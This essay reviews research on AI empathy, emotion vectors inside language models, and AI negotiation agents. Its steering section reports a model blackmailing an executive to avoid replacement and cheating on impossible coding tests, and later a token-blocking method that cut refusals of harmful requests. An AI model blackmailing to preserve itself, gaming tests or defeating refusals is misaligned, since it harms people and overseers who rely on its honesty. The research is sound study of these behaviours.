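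Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies of replies to real patients' questions. Chatbots got higher empathy ratings than healthcare professionals in 13 of them, and the two exceptions were both about dermatology. Thirteen of the 15 studies, all on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, reported enough data to combine. In these, chatbots' average lead was 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

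The largest gap in that review, at 2.08 standard deviations, came from a study comparing GPT-4's replies to patients' complaints with those of hospital patient relations officers. This is the closest of these studies to the refund case, and it suggests that an agent can easily write a better-sounding reply than trained complaints staff. It doesn't show that the patients were more satisfied, because the raters in all 15 studies were observers, not the people who had asked the questions. Fourteen of the studies also used their own measure of empathy, often a single question.

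Length explains some of these results. In one study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full replies got clearly higher ratings than the clinicians' replies, but its short ones did not. Length can't explain all of the results, though. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote much shorter replies than the psychology graduates and still got higher ratings.

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton offers an explanation that credits models with less understanding. A model has learned from the sympathetic writing of millions of people, so its replies resemble an average, and individual lapses cancel out. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Thornton compares this to a livestock fair in 1906, where hundreds of people guessed the weight of a cow and their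 average was nearly right. The comparison explains the polish of the replies well, but it is a weaker argument against understanding, since the crowd's average really was a good estimate of the cow's weight. A reply also has to fit one person's situation, which nobody in the training data had described.

### The penalty for the AI label

Raters in these studies usually don't know which replies came from a machine, and their ratings fall when they do. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the nine studies mentioned earlier, in which people valued the same reply more if they thought a person had written it. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply they believed was being written by either an AI or another participant. All the replies were AI-generated, and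 participants who believed theirs came from a person also felt better after reading it. The effect of the label persisted when the researchers changed the length of the replies, the delay or the model.

The label does not change the text, so the penalty is not evidence of what the model understands. The penalty does matter to a firm whose agent must disclose that it is an AI. Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of online support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their entire advantage once readers learned that AI had helped write them.

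The penalty came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. In the refund case, "I'm so sorry, I know how upsetting this is" would probably lose more of its effect than "You wrote to us twice and nobody answered", which is true whoever writes it and which the customer can check. An agent that has to identify itself as an AI therefore has good reason to focus on the facts of the complaint and on what it can offer.

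Disclosing that the agent is an AI may also protect the shop's human staff. Participants who suspected, unprompted, that a person had used AI to write a reply found that reply less empathic too. If customers can't tell who is writing, they may find a sincere employee's replies somewhat less empathic.

The label's effect on a negotiation is less clear. Rubin and colleagues measured how people felt about a reply, but a customer who finds an apology hollow may still accept $100 in store credit. Their participants consistently preferred a human when they wanted emotional engagement, whereas someone with broken headphones may mostly want the money.

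### From the right answer to the right action

Choosing an answer from a list is easier than dealing with an angry person. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) makes this criticism of the STEU, which tests whether the test-taker can name an emotion but not whether the resulting action would help or harm. Tests of emotion management partly address this criticism because their questions are about actions. But the test-taker still picks from a list of actions, and the person in the story never reacts to the choice.

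Some direct evidence shows that models can identify a person's mental state but fail to use it to predict what the person will do. Suppose a shopper picks up a carton of milk that has gone sour, which can't be seen from outside. A model might be asked whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, and whether they will pay for it or complain. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that, on questions like these, a small Qwen model identified the mental state 83 per cent of the time but predicted the behaviour only 51 per cent of the time. Reminding the model of the mental state raised the second figure to 62 per cent, but asking it to reason step by step did not help. Larger models may do better. A later section covers whether agents use such inferences when they bargain.

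Lv and colleagues found a similar split in conversation. GPT-5 had the second-best score on their English items with fixed answers, but came eighth out of nine when judges compared the models' replies in emotional dialogues. It often identified the feeling correctly, acknowledged it briefly and went straight on to a list of solutions. Kimi K2, which did much worse on the items, came first in the dialogues. So how well a model identifies feelings on a test is a poor guide to how well it responds to them in conversation, and vice versa.

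Anger seems to narrow the models' advantage. In *HEART* (2026), 16 models and three people from a pool of twelve wrote the next reply for each of 300 emotional support conversations. Human judges preferred the model's reply in 47 per cent of comparisons and the person's in 36 per cent, with the rest tied. One of the models, which ranked second, belongs to Hippocratic AI, which helped run the study. In 20 of the conversations the person seeking help was angry, sceptical or resistant, and the leading models only matched the average human. People more often named the tension or set a limit, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and advice that had worked elsewhere. These conversations are the most like a dispute, but 20 are too few to settle the matter.

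The tests are strong evidence that models have more than sympathetic phrases. When a text states what happened, models can usually work out what a person feels and why, at least as well as the average student, and this is cognitive empathy in the ordinary sense. They are much less reliable when people hide their feelings, as negotiators often have reason to do. Being too kind also had no downside for the models in these studies, whereas the shop loses money each time its agent gives way to the customer's anger.

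## What emotion representations inside a model do

A model's replies and test scores are only indirect evidence of what happens inside it. Researchers can also study its internal activity directly, by recording it while the model runs and by altering it.

Much of the recent work responds to an Anthropic study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for representations of emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's behaviour changed.

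### How the researchers found the emotion vectors

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are its internal activity. An emotion vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues found their vectors in five steps:

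1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "blissful", "calm", "desperate" and "vindictive".
2. Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about a character feeling each emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics (a tenant gets an eviction notice, for example). The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
3. The researchers recorded the model's activity on each story and averaged it from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
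4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
5. They recorded the activity on emotionally neutral conversations, found the directions that explained half of its variation, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

Suppose the activity were just two numbers. If the "angry" stories average (5, 2) and the stories for all emotions average (3, 3), the difference is (2, −1). If neutral conversations vary mainly in the second number, that number probably reflects something other than emotion, so the last step removes it, leaving (2, 0). To see how active "angry" is in a new text, the researchers measure how far the activity on each token points in that direction.

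Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had similar vectors. The 171 vectors differed mainly in valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. Their positions on this axis had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of valence. A second axis tracked arousal, or how intense an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues regard this as only a sanity check, because they expect much simpler word statistics to show a similar pattern.

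### Whether the vectors only track vocabulary

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that those simpler statistics can identify a story's emotion well above chance. Barenholtz tested this on 709 stories about 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated with Anthropic's instructions. The test used static word vectors instead of a language model's activity. These vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it usually appears near. Barenholtz averaged the vectors for the words in each story, ignoring word order. This method matched 41 to 51 per cent of new stories to the right emotion, compared with 8 per cent for guessing.

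A story that isn't allowed to name an emotion can still contain words associated with it. Anthropic's sample story for "desperate", for example, is about a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. So when researchers can identify an emotion from a model's activity, that activity may only reflect which words are in the text.

A better test changes the meaning of a prompt while keeping its wording almost the same. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user writes that they feel great and that a dose of Tylenol has taken away all their pain, then asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. In the early layers, activity along the "terrified" vector did not clearly differ between the two doses. In the later layers, it was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was widest just before the reply. The user sounds equally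 cheerful in both versions, so the vector wasn't tracking the user's mood. Its activity reflected the danger of the situation, which the model had inferred from the drug and the dose together.

The same thing happened with a couple planning an anniversary party. The sentence about the party was identical in both versions, but the "happy" vector was more active in the later layers when the user had said the marriage was going well than when the user had said it was going badly. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't be used to test the dose result or to explain what happens when researchers alter a vector, so whether the model does more than match vocabulary depends on these two kinds of evidence. Working out that a cheerful person is in danger is close to cognitive empathy, though it doesn't require the model to feel any fear.

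### Whose emotion the vectors represent

When a customer writes an angry message, activity along the "angry" vector might reflect the customer's anger or the tone of the coming reply. To distinguish these possibilities, Sofroniew and colleagues compared activity at the end of the user's message with activity at the last token before the reply. They used eight messages for which the emotion of a sensible reply should differ from the user's. In one, the user is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about.

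The model's emotion-related activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with its activity just before the reply. The researchers chose messages where the user's emotion and the reply's ought to differ, so this shows that the model can keep the two apart, but not how often it does. The activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content well (0.87). The activity at the end of the user's message predicted it less well (0.59), so the user's mood still had some bearing on the answer.

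This is evidence against the simplest form of affective empathy, in which the user's distress spreads to the model. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector became much more active just before the reply, including when the user had lost a job, was nervous about AI, or complained that the last answer was a waste of time. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model prepares a caring response whatever the user feels. This fits the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in replies from other models.

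An agent answering the furious headphone customer would probably also be primed to reply warmly before producing its first word. That is an inference, because none of the eight messages involved an offer or a limit on what the model could give.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for separate representations of the user's emotions and the model's own. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each randomly assigned an emotion. They found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another set, pointing in almost unrelated directions, for those of the other party. The same two sets applied to the person and the assistant, and to characters called only "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no special representation of the assistant's own emotions, though they can't rule one out.

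A negotiating agent needs something like these vectors for the other party's emotion, which let it register that a customer is angry without writing an angry reply. The vectors also seem to include how the current speaker might react to that emotion. But the dialogues don't show whether a model uses this information to choose an offer.

Human anger usually lasts for a while, so the researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state in the model. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including in dialogues where the character hid it or talked about something else. It was right 76 per cent of the time for hidden emotions and 39 per cent when the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But it failed on ordinary documents, where the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. This suggests that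 it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

The emotion vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, though a model can recover the emotion in earlier messages by attending to them. An agent that sounds warm for ten turns may be activating the same vectors each time it replies, without a continuous mood between replies.

### What steering does to preferences and plans

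The evidence so far shows that emotion vectors are active at suitable moments, but not that they affect behaviour. Steering tests whether they do by adding a vector to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues first tried it on preferences. They listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in every pair. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score, a rating used in chess, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

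They then steered the model on the words describing half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and 15 per cent after the second. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how well each vector's normal activity had predicted the model's preferences.

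These results show that the vectors affect choices, but not that the model enjoys anything. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that experiments like these don't distinguish pleasure from related states such as preferences or value judgements. The "blissful" vector might make the model feel something like pleasure at the thought of an activity, or only make it treat the activity as good. The second reading is at least as natural, because the steering acted on the activity's description.

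The next experiments involved longer tasks. In one, an AI agent reads a fictional company's emails and learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of "desperate", equal to 5 per cent of the usual size of the model's activity, raised this to 72 per cent. Subtracting "calm" raised it to 66 per cent, while adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" reduced it to zero. (The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one too often recognised that the situation was a test.)

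The result for "angry" is the most relevant to bargaining. Strengthening this representation a little made blackmail more common, but strengthening it a lot made blackmail less common, apparently because it disrupted the model's planning. At the highest strength, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over the executive. Blackmail is a kind of negotiation, since the blackmailer offers silence in return for a concession. The result suggests that a strong emotion representation could spoil an agent's strategy, though an extortion plot is very different from a dispute over headphones.

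In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed impossible tests. It could admit that they were impossible or cheat, for example by exploiting a pattern in the test data. As the researchers moved from subtracting the "desperate" representation to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent. In the example they describe in detail, the steered model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. A calm tone is therefore weak evidence that nothing like desperation is affecting an agent's decisions, and judges who read only the wording of a negotiation could miss such an influence.

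### How warmth, sycophancy and harshness are linked

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in conversations where a user makes an unlikely claim or pushes back on an earlier answer. They scored the replies for sycophancy and for harshness, meaning unnecessary criticism or negativity. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

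In one conversation, a user says that their paintings predict the future and that they are now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explains that people remember coincidences and forget the paintings that matched no later event. With the "loving" representation added, it calls the ability "a profound gift" and suggests painting sunrises. With "loving" subtracted, it makes much the same points as it does without steering, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, the reply is not sycophantic, but it is hard to call an improvement, because the model swears at the user, says they are having a mental breakdown, and tells them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

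The link between warmth and sycophancy also appeared without steering. In unsteered replies to similar claims, the "loving" vector was most active in the supportive parts and less active where the model began to disagree. When a user said that their late grandfather communicated by flickering the lights, the vector was strongly active as the model acknowledged the comfort this gave, and less active as it explained that brains are good at finding patterns.

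The warmth that makes a negotiating agent pleasant might also make it concede more. This is an inference, because the conversations involved no money, offers or reservation price, and agreeing with someone's belief is different from making a concession. The refund agent could write "You're completely right to be angry" and still offer no more than $100 in store credit. But if the link does extend to offers, a shop that tried to make its agent firmer by making it less warm might also make it ruder.

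Steering towards "calm" presents a similar problem. It reduced blackmail and cheating but increased sycophancy, so a calmer agent might make fewer threats but also accept more of what the other side says. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers should try to separate sycophancy from warmth, so that a model can disagree honestly and kindly, as a trusted adviser would. People manage this, and the unsteered reply about the paintings is a fair attempt at it, so warmth tends to come with sycophancy in this model but doesn't have to.

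The study also compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, using the same emotion vectors. After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active just before a reply, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. When a user called the model basically perfect, the earlier version said it was flattered, while the later one said that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". At least on these prompts, Anthropic's post-training seems to have made the model less inclined to flatter people in return, which complicates the idea that post-training makes models eager to please. Overall patterns of activity remained similar, with a before-and-after correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. This suggests that the model learned most of its emotion concepts from human writing in the first stage of training.

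### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't examine Claude's internal activity, so they have tested the findings on open models, which anyone can download. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) followed Anthropic's method on two small models, with nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. The main axis again correlated with people's ratings of valence, at up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, close to Anthropic's 0.81. But these are the best figures from dozens of layers, and in some layers of both models the correlation was near zero.

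The arousal axis was much weaker, reaching only about 0.2 when Apertus had written the stories and 0.45 when Gemma had, compared with 0.66 in Claude. The method's results therefore depend partly on which model writes the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues did no steering, so their replication covers only the arrangement of the vectors, which is the part that Barenholtz's word statistics call into question.

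Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of model-written stories by using people's Reddit comments. They found a similar arrangement by valence and arousal in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the much larger LLaMA-3-70B. But they analysed only comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, about 19 per cent of them for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral. They also left out Qwen and some other LLaMA models because these were too poor at naming emotions, so the results can't show that every language model organises emotions this way.

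One apparent failure to replicate probably comes from a difference in method. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports that in small models the vectors for even opposite emotions, such as "happy" and "sad", pointed in broadly similar directions. But Jeong subtracted the average activity for neutral text, whereas Anthropic subtracted the average across all the emotions. Jeong's method leaves whatever emotional stories have in common in every vector, which makes the vectors more alike. Anthropic's method makes the vectors sum to zero, so some pairs have to point in opposing directions. Those pairs turned out to be emotions like joy and sadness, which counts in favour of Anthropic's result.

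Jeong's steering results agree better with Anthropic's. Across nine models, adding an emotion vector changed the text in the expected direction in 37 of 40 comparisons, according to a separate emotion classifier. Some of these models are probably thousands of times smaller than today's leading systems. In GPT-2, a model from 2019, doubling the strength of "calm" cut the classifier's estimate of anger from 95 per cent to 4. However, these experiments measured the tone of the text, not whether the model made different decisions.

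Only one of the replications, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tested sycophancy. It steered Llama 3.1-8B along separate valence and arousal axes while the model answered multiple-choice questions from users who had stated their own opinion. On political questions, the model normally agreed with the user 78 per cent of the time. Steering towards unpleasant emotion reduced this to 47 per cent, which fits Anthropic's finding that a less warm model is less sycophantic. But on another set of questions, steering towards either pleasant or unpleasant emotion reduced agreement.

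The arousal results fit less well. Higher arousal raised agreement on the political questions to 84 per cent, and lower arousal reduced it to 61 per cent. Yet steering Claude towards calm, a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because calm is also pleasant and choosing an answer from a list is a different task from replying to someone in distress. But "calm" may not have the same effect in another firm's agent.

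Sun and colleagues also propose a simpler explanation of why steering works, which they call lexical mediation. Words that signal refusal, such as "can't", lie nearer the unpleasant, low-arousal end of the two axes than words that signal compliance, such as "Here". Steering towards pleasant or intense emotion therefore makes the compliant words more likely, and the rest of the reply follows from them. To test this, they stopped the model from updating the scores of 21 of these words after the first word of a reply. Without any steering, Llama refused 26 per cent of harmful requests, down from 86.5 per cent. Doing the same to 21 random words had no effect.

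If the same process operates in bargaining, an agent might give a refund partly because its reply happened to begin with "Of course". That would be a much shallower influence than a change in the agent's judgement of what the customer deserves. However, the experiment with the 21 words covered refusals, not sycophancy or offers, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that this process is the only mechanism. It also doesn't easily explain Claude's cheating on the coding tests, where steering changed the model's plan without visibly changing its tone.

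### Whether these are emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would and that internal representations of emotion concepts cause this behavior. They say this doesn't imply any subjective experience. They accept that the model learned these representations in order to predict characters in human writing, but they reject the conclusion that the emotions are "just" role-play and can be ignored. The model does all its work by playing the character of an assistant, so whatever shapes the character also shapes the work, including any real refunds it gives to customers.

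The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the name is too strong. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), they argue that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how a person deals with it. A frightened person attends to the threat, decides faster and gets ready to run, and these changes last until the danger has passed. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting. But they point out that the same emotion looks different in the brain from one occasion to the next, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like knowledge of what fear means than fear itself.

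This point about consistency is weaker than it looks because Anthropic averaged over 1,200 stories for each emotion, which gives one fixed vector however much the individual stories differ. The vectors therefore can't show whether Claude's activity varies as much as a brain's does, or that each emotion has a uniform signature in the model.

On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's emotion vectors affect its output like any other feature of the text, without narrowing its attention, speeding up its decisions or shifting its motivation. Anthropic's results support them on how long the changes last. Its researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one, and in the steering experiments the emotion persisted because they kept adding the vector.

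Goldenberg and Gross's claims about attention and speed are less secure. They acknowledge that the study looked at what Claude produces, so it did not measure either. A language model always runs through the same layers, but the earlier words it draws on change with the text, and a model that writes out its reasoning may take ten lines or a hundred to reach a decision. Researchers could test whether emotion vectors affect both. The coding experiment already shows one change of the kind Goldenberg and Gross ask for, since adding the "desperate" vector made a different type of response much more likely.

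Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that the vectors influence behaviour but argues that a model lacks three things that would make an emotion its own: something at stake for it, a continuous history, and a stable sense of itself and its values. Without these, an agent can produce a courageous or grateful reply but can't become courageous or grateful through what happens to it. Anthropic found no lasting state and no representation reserved for the assistant, which fits this account. The lack of a history may matter little in a single refund dispute, where the agent can reread every message, but it would matter more with a customer who comes back every month and has learned which complaints get results.

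Zare also points out that an emotion representation has no obvious equivalent of a belief's accuracy. A reply can be more or less appropriate, but someone has to decide what counts as appropriate. Steering results can't determine how much warmth the headphone customer should get. The shop has to decide that, based on what it owes the customer as well as what calms them down.

The argument about stakes raises the practical question of whether a real limit affects a bargaining agent differently from a description of one. Zare contrasts a robot's battery, which runs out, with a sentence about a battery, which a model can ignore or later text can contradict. One proposed test would give an agent a limited number of actions and check whether using them up affects its planning differently from reading about such a limit. In one suggestive example from Anthropic, the "desperate" vector became active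 during a long coding session when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. But a single session with no comparison can't show whether the limit itself or only the text about it activated the vector.

An agent's reservation price is also only text in its instructions, so the agent loses nothing by selling the $600 laptop for $500, whereas a person would lose $100. A distressed or angry message could therefore outweigh the instruction more easily than it would outweigh a person's own loss, though none of these studies tested this. The shop can enforce its limit without relying on the agent by having its payment system reject any store credit above $100.

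## Whether agents turn knowledge of the other side into strategy

The cap on store credit stops the refund agent from exceeding $100, but it doesn't stop the agent from offering the whole $100 in its first message. To bargain better than that, the agent has to use what it knows about the customer, and the views on empathy differ here. If models understand people, their offers should reflect that understanding. But a model may also read the other side correctly and still not act on it.

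### A concession traded and a concession given away

Suppose the laptop seller, whose cost is $600, has come down to $800 with ordinary delivery. The buyer, who would pay up to $900, mentions needing the laptop by Friday for an exam. Fast delivery is worth an extra $80 to the buyer and costs the seller $20. The seller could respond in two ways:

| Offer | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
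| $800, ordinary delivery (now) | $200 | $100 | $300 |
| $800, fast delivery | $180 | $180 | $360 |
| $850, fast delivery | $230 | $130 | $360 |

The seller can add fast delivery for free or ask for $50 more in return, which still leaves the buyer better off than before. Both responses show that the seller noticed the buyer's worry about Friday. Both also close the deal and add the same $60 to the joint gain, so neither that measure nor the deal rate can distinguish them. A seller may have good reasons to be generous, but an agent that always gives the delivery away isn't using what it knows to benefit its owner.

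### Informed agents in a car sale

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in simulated car sales. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated ten terms, including price, model, warranty, delivery date and the value of the buyer's old car. Each agent had random private weights for how much each term mattered to it. The researchers scored every deal for each side from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the simulations with DeepSeek-R1.

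In some conditions an agent also received a ranked list of the other side's preferences, sorted into "critical", "important" and "flexible". The prompt advised it to treat the critical items as leverage and demand something for them. Each condition had 100 trials, with these results for Qwen:

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
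| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew what the other side wanted, the buyer gained. The seller's fall of 0.044 is small enough to be chance, and with DeepSeek it was only 0.016, so it is safe to conclude only that the list did not help sellers. The buyer's rise was much clearer and almost identical in the two models.

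The agents had taken note of the list. They wrote out their reasoning before each offer, and another model extracted their beliefs about the other side from it. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 70 per cent by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers' accuracy improved more slowly. This is limited evidence of understanding, because the informed agents had the answers in their prompts. The uninformed agents' results are better evidence of inference. Those agents beat chance but were much less accurate than the informed ones.

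Cosentino and colleagues then examined each turn in which an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, and checked whether the same offer also improved the agent's position on its own top priorities, as the $850 laptop offer does. Usually it didn't, and the average change was near zero or negative. The informed side tended to get the least in return, whether only the seller or only the buyer had the list.

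That measure would miss a seller who gives way in one turn and gets something back in the buyer's next offer, but the final contracts show the same pattern. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. On average, their prices differed by less than $1,000 from those in deals where the buyer gave way.

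In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the opening price and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. First offers influence human negotiators too, but a seller who knows that a buyer cares far more about the warranty than the price should be able to move away from the opening figure, and these sellers mostly didn't.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem by making both agents write a trade plan before every offer, naming something to give and something to ask for. Among informed Qwen agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent and brought the deals no closer to an efficient contract. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for $7,000 for the old car. Although each agent's plan was sensible by itself, the seller's next plan undid the buyer's by putting the old car back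 at $5,000, while adding free accessories.

### The path of offers, and the questions models don't ask

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared models with people over a whole sequence of offers. The task was to bargain over a house listed at $240,000. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The human negotiations came from an earlier study. The models were four small ones from OpenAI (o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini), and each played both sides of 100 negotiations.

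The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the round and y is the offer. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so d is the middle of the negotiator's price range and b is half the range's width. The size of a sets how abruptly the negotiator concedes, and c sets when. For a seller with d = 235 and b = 5 (both in thousands of dollars), a = −1 and c = −3, the five offers would be about $239,800, $238,800, $235,000, $231,200 and $230,200. This seller concedes little at first, much more in the middle rounds, and little again at the end.

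A rigidity index measures the share of the negotiation that falls outside that quick middle stretch. It is calculated as 1 − 1.32/(|a| × number of rounds), which gives 0.74 for this seller. When they could talk freely, people scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers, while the models scored between 0.01 and 0.39 as buyers.

Shah and colleagues interpret the lowest of these scores, from GPT-4.1-mini, as a sign that the buyer complied too readily. Judging from their other figures, the buyer seems to have hardly moved. Its offers centred on $225,000, the best price a buyer could get, and the typical deal was at that price. A buyer who hardly moves produces a nearly flat line, which the index can't distinguish from slow, steady conceding. The seller, another copy of the same model, conceded everything. Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their minimum price early, against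 their instructions. People typically settled at $230,000, exactly halfway.

The researchers also varied which side was under pressure. Some sellers had to sell in a recession, and some buyers had young children and no other house in mind. The models mostly failed to adjust. However, the prompts in these scenarios gave buyers a target of $225,000, so buyers that opened at that price may simply have been following the prompt.

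The comparison of tactics is more relevant to empathy. GPT-4.1 labelled the strategy in each turn, and human annotators corrected the labels and merged them into 12 types. "Active listening and empathetic probing" made up 30 per cent of the strategies people used and under 5 per cent for every model. A seller finds out about Friday's exam by probing. Gueorguieva and colleagues found the same shortage of questions in models' supportive replies, but those were single replies, whereas the other side in the house sale could have answered. Some models bluffed instead, and o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for people.

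Shah and colleagues also conclude that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, but four small models from one company can't establish that.

### When tone can't change the price

The car sale tested only preferences and involved no emotion on either side. In the house sale, empathy appears only as the name of a tactic. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to emotion with TERMS-Bench, a benchmark that varies the other side's tone. That tone conveys goodwill or pressure rather than anger or distress. Other experiments directly test how much agents concede to anger or distress.

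In TERMS-Bench the model bargains over one price with a program, which works as follows:

1. The program draws a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance, which may be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.
2. In each round, it applies fixed rules to decide whether to accept, walk away or name a new price.
3. Only then does it draw a tone. The feeling may be positive, neutral or negative, and the posture may be to concede, hold or press.
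4. GPT-5.2 writes a message that expresses the chosen tone along with the decision.

The tone therefore can't alter the offer it comes with. It can still be useful because, in some versions of the program, it reflects the stance, which affects later offers. With each offer, the program closes part of the gap between its last price and its limit, and a conciliatory program closes more of it than an aggressive one. Each version with a revealing tone is paired with one that has the same pricing rules but a noncommittal tone, so any difference in results between the two must come from how the model responded to the words.

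All 13 models earned less when the tone was revealing. The loss ranged from 0.9 per cent of the distance between the two sides' limits for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically reliable for nine of the models. In the laptop sale, where the limits are $300 apart, that would be between about $3 and $19. The losses are small, but a revealing tone should have raised earnings. An agent that watched only the prices should have done equally well in both versions, so these agents would have earned more by ignoring the tone.

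Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made them erratic. That is plausible, but a difference in average earnings doesn't show which kind of message caused the loss. In another version, based on real Amazon products, the agent could see a normal market price, and the loss shrank for all eleven models tested. A shop might get a similar benefit by telling its agent how much comparable complaints have settled for, so that the agent relies less on how the customer sounds.

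### Misreading, poor planning or trained helpfulness

A defender of the models could reply that an agent does understand what the other side wants, but plans badly or has learned to be too obliging.

Agents often don't know what the other side wants. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents from two unnamed model families negotiated 160 contracts with five issues each. A model was then asked to identify the other side's top priority from the transcript. It was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue in every contract, but 77 per cent of the deals didn't include it.

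The reader's mistakes came partly from assuming that the other side wanted the same things it did. When the researchers kept the transcript the same and changed only the reader's own interests, the reader named the other side's top priority correctly 67 per cent of the time if their interests matched and 52 per cent if they were opposed. Changing the tone of the other side's messages mattered less, with accuracy at 53 per cent for an assertive tone and 47 per cent for an accommodating one. A refund agent with the same habit might assume that the customer, like the shop, cares mainly about the money, and overlook the two ignored messages.

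Trained helpfulness explains some of these concessions. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that the openness and agreeableness that make a model a pleasant assistant also make it a poor representative. In one of their marketplace tasks, Qwen3-4B, a small model, acted as the buyer and revealed its limit or its budget in 62 per cent of its opening messages. Its average first offer was 96 per cent of the most it could pay. In another game, when the other side resisted, it accepted a single book, which was worth nothing to it.

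The prompts in the car sale also encouraged accommodation. Cosentino and colleagues told both agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above their reservation value was better than none. They had set that value at the worst contract the agent's range allowed, so almost any deal qualified. Some of the accommodation therefore came from the agents following instructions, although those instructions also included not giving things away for nothing.

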